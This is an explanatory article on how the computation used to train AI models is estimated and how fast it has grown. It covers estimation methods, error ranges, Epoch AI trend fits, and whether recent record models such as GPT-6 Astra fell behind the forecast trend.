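# Growth in the Computation Used to Train AI, and Whether It Is the Smoothest Trend in AI Progress

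## What is training computation, and how is it estimated?

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s, by contrast, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶, roughly three thousand times as many. That is the highest figure in the database of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, according to Our World in Data, which publishes charts of the data.

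Many forecasters regard the growth of training computation as the most regular trend in AI. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works on measuring AI capabilities, describes the broader intuition that AI progress is remarkably steady as well as fast. He says people rarely come to this view through argument. Instead, they make their own forecasts, see that extending a straight line through past data predicts better, and accept the view. He offers the essay as an illustration, not proof, and most of it concerns what models can do rather than the resources used to build them.

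Training computation looks like the best candidate for the smoothest trend in AI progress. It can be measured in the same unit for a model from the 1950s as for one from 2026, and it has no maximum score. It also depends on chips and money, which outsiders can partly track before a model appears. Epoch AI compared simple exponential growth with several other curves and found that none fit robustly better, though it could not rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI also calls training computation a useful proxy for what models can do, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". If growth is steadily exponential and computation is a good proxy, forecasters can extend the trend to predict what future models will be able to do. However, developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, so many of the figures are estimates.

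### What the computer does during training

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The formula takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the ones before it. For each batch of text, the computer uses the parameters to predict the tokens (the forward pass), then calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error (the backward pass). It adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next batch, over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

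Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, and the later stages, called post-training, make it good at tasks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The computation used in this stage is much harder for outsiders to estimate than the computation used in pretraining.

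### Growth on a logarithmic axis

Charts of training computation use a logarithmic axis because the amounts vary so widely. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would sit about 2% of the way up an ordinary chart tall enough to include GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-3 would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step up multiplies the number by ten, which is one order of magnitude. Growth by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, and a larger factor makes the line steeper.

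If training computation multiplies by *g* each year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g* months and grows by log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude a year. For example, computation that grows fivefold each year doubles every 5.2 months and grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The 4.3 in the table is Our World in Data's yearly growth factor for notable models since 2010. Notable models are those that meet Epoch AI's criteria, such as a record result, more than 1,000 citations or wide use.

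| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | about 1,000× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | about 59,000× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | about 1 million× |
| 4.3× | 5.7 months | 0.63 | about 2.2 million× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 9.8 million× |

Growth rates of four and five times a year sound similar, but after a decade the results differ by a factor of more than nine. A logarithmic axis also makes scatter look smaller. A model trained with twice the computation that the trend predicts sits only 0.3 orders of magnitude above the line, which is hard to see on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude. A straight line on such a chart is therefore weaker evidence of regular growth than it appears.

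### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate training computation with one multiplication:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass adds four more because it requires two calculations, each with about as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on a layer's parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result the computer needs to continue back to the previous layer. Updating the parameters adds little computation because the computer does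 it once per batch of text.

GPT-3 is the usual worked example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens in an appendix. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation ignores attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total in models of that kind. The paper also expresses the result as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

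The shortcut can overestimate computation when some parameters are not used in arithmetic. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, includes the example of the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying six by all 213 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too high, because about 62 million of the parameters are in look-up tables that involve no multiplication. The error is smaller in very large models, where such tables hold a small share of the parameters.

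The error can be far larger for mixture-of-experts models. Each token passes through only a few of such a model's many sub-networks, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too large.

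### Counting the chips

Where the developer keeps the size of the model secret, analysts turn to the hardware:

training computation ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%, but some runs fall outside it. Epoch AI's examples include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. An analyst who has to guess utilisation can therefore get a run's training computation wrong by a factor of about two, even if everything else is known exactly, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough detail.

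Estimates for GPT-4 apply the method to limited evidence, because OpenAI did not publish the model's design. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, set out details gathered from many sources. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites that analysis as putting the hardware at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked figures, adds a utilisation of 32% to 36%, and attributes the low number partly to failures that forced the run to restart from saved copies.

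An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Multiplying this by 25,000 chips, 35% utilization, and the 8.2 million seconds in 95 days gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end of each reported range gives 1.9 × 10²⁵, and the high end gives 2.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵. The result changes little across the reported ranges, but the whole calculation depends on one leak.

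Analysts often lack some of the figures this formula needs. In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quoted a post in which Huang, the head of Nvidia, said GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 units of a product that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips. The article's headline treats the units as chips, but its text treats them as racks, which would mean 72 times as many chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which suggests that the figure refers to chips. Estimating the training computation would still require the run's duration and utilisation rate.

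Training computation can also be estimated from cost instead of chip data. For Mistral Large, a French model, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by the price of renting the hardware. Anthropic said that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which led to an estimate between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

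When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the hardware, Epoch AI infers training computation from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training computation, using models whose training computation it knows. It then finds the training computation on the curve that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵).

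To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for one known model, or one family of models, at a time and predicted it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, about a third too low. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴, 4.6 times too high. The tests could only use models whose developers are open about their training, and the method may do worse on models whose developers are not, which are the ones it is meant for.

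The method's weakness is its assumption that models with equal scores used equal training computation. Better training techniques and data also raise scores, so the method overestimates the computation used for models that benefit from them. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because improved techniques would have made the estimate too high. It also excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and so gain accuracy from computation spent after training. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is least useful for the models whose developers disclose the least.

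It is also circular to use estimates derived from benchmark scores to study whether training computation grows more smoothly than those scores, or how closely the two move together. The recorded training computation for GPT-4o, for example, is a transformed benchmark score, so plotting one against the other partly recovers the curve that Epoch AI drew. Epoch AI labels such estimates in its database so that analysts can exclude them, and advises doing so in any study of benchmarks and computation. Most older figures are unaffected because they come from published details, but removing the affected models also removes some of the most capable ones of their time.

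### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, each with a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means the estimate is within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI uses "Confident" when a developer reports the chips used, the days of training and the utilisation. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which reproduces Epoch AI's definitions, lists a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast as typical grounds for "Likely".

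GPT-4 is Epoch AI's example of a "Speculative" record. Taken literally, the label means that GPT-4's training computation could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's. That range is wider than anyone who accepts the leak would believe, because the label also has to cover the chance that the leak is wrong. The label also describes the least certain of three recorded quantities (training computation, parameters and amount of data), so it can overstate the error in training computation alone.

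These factors are easier to judge when converted into time. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months, and a factor of 31 a little over two years. The trend has covered about ten orders of magnitude since 2010, and independent errors in the estimates for individual models largely cancel over that range, so the long-run slope is fairly reliable. A claim that growth sped up or slowed down in the past two years is unreliable if it depends on a handful of "Speculative" points.

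Errors do not cancel out when many estimates share them. If analysts assume the same hardware utilisation for every recent training run and that figure is too high, their estimates for those runs will all be too high, and the trend line will bend upward.

### What the count includes

Even a perfectly reported figure depends on how operations are counted. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, to match the way chip makers state peak speeds, while some software tools count it as one. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for number format. A computer can store each number in 32 bits, 16 or fewer, and the shorter formats are less precise but much faster. According to Epoch AI's survey, the chips used for AI research in 2021 had an average peak speed of 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.7 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit. A developer that switched from 32-bit to 16-bit could perform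 more than five times as many operations on the same chips in the same time. Each operation would be less precise, but Epoch AI's database would count it the same. Large models before 2019 typically used 32 bits and later ones 16, so some of the historical growth in training computation reflects this change.

For reinforcement learning, the estimate must also include the computation used to generate the attempts the model trains on. Generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes the usual six, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a total of eight. In one of its runs, a model of about 7 billion parameters trained for 50 steps, each with 128 problems, eight attempts per problem and an average of 4,200 tokens per attempt. That comes to 215 million tokens and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

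The factor of eight is right only if the model trains on everything it generates, and often it does not. In the baseline run analysed in *Divergent Paths* (2026), the training method discarded any group of attempts that all earned the same score, because such a group doesn't show which behaviour to strengthen. Generating attempts took 89% of the FLOP and training on them took 11%. An outsider who applied the usual factor of six to the number of tokens the model trained on would have missed almost nine-tenths of the total. The hardware method is also difficult to apply here, because chips sit idle more during generation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation for reinforcement learning of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so an estimate could be off by a factor of several.

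None of this mattered much while reinforcement learning used little computation. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A 50% error in the later stages therefore changed the total by only about 0.5%. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning very quickly, and Transformer reported in 2025 that its cost was becoming comparable with that of pretraining. There is some experimental evidence that its share will keep rising. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the training budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. These percentages may not apply to models as large and general as GPT-6 Astra.

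Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, which makes it unclear what computation to count. Epoch AI asks whether the computation used to train a large model should count towards a small one that learns from its output, and leaves the question open. Including it could raise the small model's figure by a large factor.

The count also includes only the final training run, which produces the released model. It omits earlier experiments, failed runs and models the company never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments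 tend to keep chips less busy. Still, a company could double its research effort without changing its position on the chart, or rise sharply by shifting chips from experiments to one big run.

### Models with no figure

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, including many of the newest leading models. Figures were already missing in 2024, when *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed another 86 that might qualify but lacked the details needed to confirm it. The paper urged developers to report training computation and noted that some laboratories may train large models without announcing them.

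The absences are unlikely to be random, since developers have the most reason to hide the details of their best work. This affects any trend drawn through frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those in the top 10 by training computation at release. A model can enter the top 10 only if someone has estimated its training computation. The seven highest entries in December 2026 all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic has no model among them, and we can't tell from the list alone whether its training runs were smaller or too little was known to estimate them. If the missing runs include some of the largest, the recorded frontier is too low for recent models, and recent growth looks slower than it was.

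## How fast has training computation grown, and how smooth is the trend?

Training computation doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s until around 2010, and about every six months after that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in 123 systems, a collection that later grew into Epoch AI's database. The early figure is rough (95% interval: 17 to 29 months) because it comes from only 19 systems spread over nearly six decades. At that rate, computation grew about 1.5-fold a year, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

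The faster period began with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues found that growth sped up at that point, without a sudden jump in the amount of computation. Their estimate of the doubling time is 5.6 or 5.7 months, depending on whether the trend starts in 2010 or 2012, so computation grew a little more than fourfold each year. They also saw a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. These models used about 100 times as much computation as the main trend, but their computation grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

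Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 estimates for notable models, more than three times as many as before. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 for language models in the top 5 by training computation, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
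| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top 10 at release, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

The 9.5 for language models is the outlier. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small in 2017, grew very quickly as they caught up with other AI models, and slowed once the biggest of them had become the biggest AI models of any kind, around the time of GPT-3. The other rates since 2010 all lie between 4 and 5.5, which is why forecasters often quote "4 to 5 times a year".

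That agreement doesn't yet make the trend smooth. "Smooth" can mean that models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, that the line's slope stays constant over time, or that the line correctly predicts the training computation of models built after it was drawn. A trend can be smooth in one of these senses but not in another.

### Scatter around the line

Training computation varies widely across notable models as a whole. Falcon-180B, a language model, and Swift, a robotics model, came out within eight days of each other in 2023, and Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation differ by a factor of about 70 million. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of training computation for 428 notable models released since 2010 has an R² of 0.60, which means that release date accounts for 60% of the variation. The rest comes from differences between models of the same age.

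The models with the most training computation lie much closer to their trend line than notable models as a whole. Epoch AI split its data into ten parts, fitted a line to nine of them, used it to predict the models in the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The mean squared error was 3.27 for all notable models and 0.53 for models that ranked in the top 10 by training computation when released (leaving out two AlphaGo versions). Epoch AI does not state the unit, but these errors match its reported confidence intervals for the slopes only if the logarithms are in base ten, so that an error of 1 means one order of magnitude.

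Taking the square root gives a typical error of 1.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 64) for all notable models and 0.73 (a factor of about 5) for the top 10. At each group's own growth rate, that is three years of growth for notable models and one year for the top 10. The line is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a randomly chosen notable model used. Some of the error comes from mistakes in the computation estimates and would be there even if developers had followed the line exactly.

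### Stability of the slope

The estimated growth rate for all notable models has changed little as data have accumulated. It was 4.4 times a year in Epoch AI's 2022 analysis, 4.1 in the 2024 study, 4.7 in Epoch AI's regression on models up to September 2025, and 4.3 in figures Our World in Data published in December 2026. The estimates are not independent, since each data set contains most of the one before, but a large change in the growth rate would still have affected them noticeably.

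A more demanding test is whether some other curve fits better than a straight line. Epoch AI compared four curves on a logarithmic axis:

- a simple exponential, which is a straight line
- a kinked line, whose slope changes at one date
- a discontinuous line, which can also jump up or down at that date
- a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising

It scored each with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises each extra parameter, with lower scores being better. It then refitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how often the more complicated curves beat the straight line.

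| Curve | BIC, notable models | Beat the straight line | BIC, top 10 without two AlphaGo versions | Beat the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,352 | | 222 | |
| Kinked | 1,358 | 42% of resamples | 202 | 100% of resamples |
| Discontinuous | 1,361 | 46% | 203 | 100% |
| Hyperbolic | 1,355 | 24% | 262 | 0% |

For notable models, the straight line has the best score, but not decisively. This is weaker support for steady growth than it seems, because the scatter is wide enough to hide a substantial recent change of pace. When Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to notable models, the 90% interval for the growth rate after the kink ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year.

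For the top 10 models, which have less scatter, a break in the trend appears in every resample. The fitted trend bends around the start of 2018, after which training computation grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI found the same result with every cut-off it tried, from the top 5 to the top 20. The slope therefore demonstrably changed in the group that looks smoother. The change is small compared with the scatter, and including it lowers the mean squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. A straight line would fit models within the period almost as well, but extending it would make forecasts of later growth too steep.

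How much growth slowed depends on whether the data include two models from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both were far above the trend line, and Epoch AI left them out because most of their computation went into simulated games of Go. Including them lowers estimated growth over the roughly six years after the kink from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. If the line can also jump, the estimates are 4.4 with them and 4.8 without.

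Later revisions have weakened the case for treating the pair as outliers. An analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training computation as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/300 as much, possibly because it excludes the simulated games. How computation is counted for two programs can change the apparent history of the largest models.

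The definition of a large model matters even more. Sevilla and colleagues picked out large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold for how far a model stood above others of its time that reproduced their selection. When Epoch AI applied that definition to its 2024 data, the training computation of large models grew 3.7 times a year. Under its new definition, which counts models that were in the top 10 at release, it grew 5.3 times a year. Over fourteen years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 100. Epoch AI prefers the new definition because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. That choice seems right, but the growth rate of frontier models still depends on which models are counted.

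### Forecasting later models

Some of the trends that fit their data most closely have produced the worst forecasts. The seven large models from September 2015 to December 2017 in the data of Sevilla and colleagues lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.95, the highest in their paper. Their training computation doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year. Over the next four years, the growth rate for large models was only about 2.6-fold a year. A 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months across 15 systems, but that pace did not last either. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, but this slower pace was also temporary.

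The rate of 4 to 5 times a year has been more accurate. Epoch AI extended this trend from GPT-3 in May 2020 to later models. For March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, fourfold growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. For December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for that model.

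However, this check was made afterwards, using growth rates fitted to data that already included both models. Epoch AI also calculated the growth rates a forecaster would have found in June 2020, which were 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the top 10. Projecting forward from GPT-3 at those rates puts the training computation of the largest model in December 2023 between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁶, a fifteenfold range. Gemini Ultra falls within that range, but so would many other outcomes.

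The years since GPT-4 are a fairer test, because by 2024 Epoch AI had published the rate and recommended it as a baseline for the future. The table projects growth at that rate from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and compares the projection with estimates for later record-setting models.

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
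| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |

The forecast worked well for about two years. Grok 3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, was between the two lines, and Grok 4 was just below the lower one. The record then fell behind the forecast. GPT-6 Astra came fourteen months after Grok 4 and used 1.9 times as much training computation, while the trend implied an increase of five to six times or more. Its estimated training computation is between a sixth and a third of the forecast, a level the forecast had reached nine to thirteen months earlier. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record grew about 3 times a year.

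A forecast from a later starting point also missed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published three months after Grok 3, assumed growth of 4.6 times a year in its central scenario. Starting from Grok 3, growth at that rate would reach about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

A forecast based on counting chips was more accurate than extending the trend. Extending the line from GPT-4 would have put the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP between August and December 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that year that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. He reasoned that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. No model with a published compute estimate had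 reached 10²⁷ FLOP by early December 2026.

### Why the record fell behind

Estimation error could account for part of the gap. Even Epoch AI's most reliable estimates can be off by a factor of three, which is enough to bring GPT-6 Astra up to the fourfold line. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates for recent models. It first listed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later at 2.1 × 10²⁶. The gap is also about the size of the typical error for a top-10 model. But a record-holder is the largest model of its time and should be above a line through the top 10, so a record-holder well below the line is stronger evidence of a slowdown than another model equally far below it would be.

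Someone may also have completed a larger run without disclosing enough for an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the two highest scorers on its index of model capabilities in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither has a published compute estimate above GPT-6 Astra's. The hardware for a larger run exists. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, each with a peak speed of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. OpenAI is less likely to have completed a larger undisclosed run before September 2026, because at launch it described GPT-6 Astra as the product of its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

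Another possibility is that the record and the trend measure different things. The dashboard's fivefold rate comes from a line through the top 5 language models, which can rise faster than the record when other companies catch up with the leader. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead, with nearly eight times the training computation of the previous record-holder, so growth measured from GPT-4 looks slow. In Epoch AI's table, the largest language model as of September 2025 had used 24 times as much computation as GPT-4, the largest as of March 2023. Over the same period, the computation used for the third-largest model grew about 80-fold. That figure depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-4.5, the third-largest model in 2025, and the earlier estimate for that model lowers it to about 25-fold.

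The dashboard's trend may also give little weight to the most recent period. Epoch AI says the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. A rise that large takes 5.7 years at five times a year, so a line starting in early 2020 would end in late 2025, before most of the shortfall appeared.

A real slowdown seems to be at least part of the explanation. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024. If the supply of new chips grows at that rate while the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of new chips must double every year. The evidence from spending is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples, and new chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Leading companies may therefore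 be able to afford more than fourfold yearly growth in computation and be putting the extra chips to other uses.

One record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The fourfold rate could still hold if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is too low by a factor of three, or if another company has finished a run three times as large as that estimate. The fivefold rate would hold only if the estimate is too low by a factor of six or there is a much larger undisclosed run, so it looks doubtful as a description of the record since mid-2025.

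### GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models are the clearest example of a company deliberately leaving the trend. In Epoch AI's table, training computation grew 106-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 163-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People came to expect an increase of about 100-fold with each new number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although Epoch AI did not give a figure for GPT-5.

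The main reason was that researchers found a cheaper way to improve models. OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models in September 2024, and researchers learned to get large gains from computation used after pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining now needs $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI treats the tenfold estimate as rough, because it came from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

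This explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 too. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training requires many experiments and specially prepared data, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better than OpenAI's at coding. Speaking to Transformer, You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which from OpenAI's point of view was "a big disaster".

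Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, training a model with 100 times as much computation as GPT-4 would have required about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, a commitment he called "pretty irresponsible". Epoch AI mentions another possible motive, that smaller models cost less to run for users, but questions how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

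These reasons come from outside analysts, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that the reversal was temporary. It expected fast-growing post-training to soon make up a large part of the total, after which further growth would require larger runs. It also predicted that the next flagship would use more training computation than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra used about 4.5 times as much. But growth did not return to the old pattern of 100-fold steps. Two such steps would have given GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times the training computation of GPT-4, and the estimated ratio is about 45.

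The reversal also did not mean that OpenAI was using less computation overall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5.

Elsewhere, too, the best models were generally no longer the largest. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training computation, even though the computation used to train the largest models was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when the company previewed it, used more computation than many of its rivals but did not clearly outperform them. The trend for the largest models would therefore have been a poor predictor of how much computation the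 best model of 2025 would use.

### How choosing the largest models smooths the line

A chart of the top 10 models by training computation omits most of what happened at a company like OpenAI in 2025. If a new model uses less computation than its predecessor and misses the top 10, the chart shows no dip. The computation needed to enter the top 10 can only rise, so the lowest points on the chart rise with it, whatever the rest of the field does.

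The typical error falls from a factor of 64 for notable models to a factor of 5 for the top 10, partly because sorting models by training computation and keeping the top of the list would narrow the scatter even if the models had nothing in common. Leading developers also have similar ambitions and buy similar chips, which keeps their models close together. The growth rate depends less on the cut-off. Epoch AI found rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for every choice from the top 5 to the top 20.

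A trend fitted to fewer models depends more on each one. In a typical year since 2010, only three models have used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest run, according to Epoch AI. Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting lines to record-setting models because a few expensive projects can dominate the result. In their data, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raised the R² for record-setting models after 2016 from 0.66 to 0.93.

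Selecting only OpenAI's numbered models can make growth in training computation look very regular, at about 100-fold per version. But the versions were not evenly spaced. The gaps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about 8, 15 and 34 months. Training computation grew about 53-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The trend was smooth only when plotted against the version number, which OpenAI chose. Epoch AI calculated a growth rate of 10.9-fold a year for the five flagship models up to 2024, with a 90% interval from 4 to 63.

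R² also tends to be higher over longer periods, even if models stay just as far from the trend line, because it compares the scatter with the total rise. For the models collected by Sevilla and colleagues, R² was 0.70 for 2010 to 2022 but only 0.33 for 2016 to 2022, although the growth rates were fairly similar. Most forecasts cover only a few years, over which the scatter is large compared with the expected growth, so the lower R² is more relevant to them.

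A sixfold error, the larger of the two shortfalls for GPT-6 Astra, moves a point by only about 6% of the height of a logarithmic chart that starts with the smallest notable models of 2010. But Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI, and six times that is $3 billion.

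## Why has training computation risen so steadily?

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

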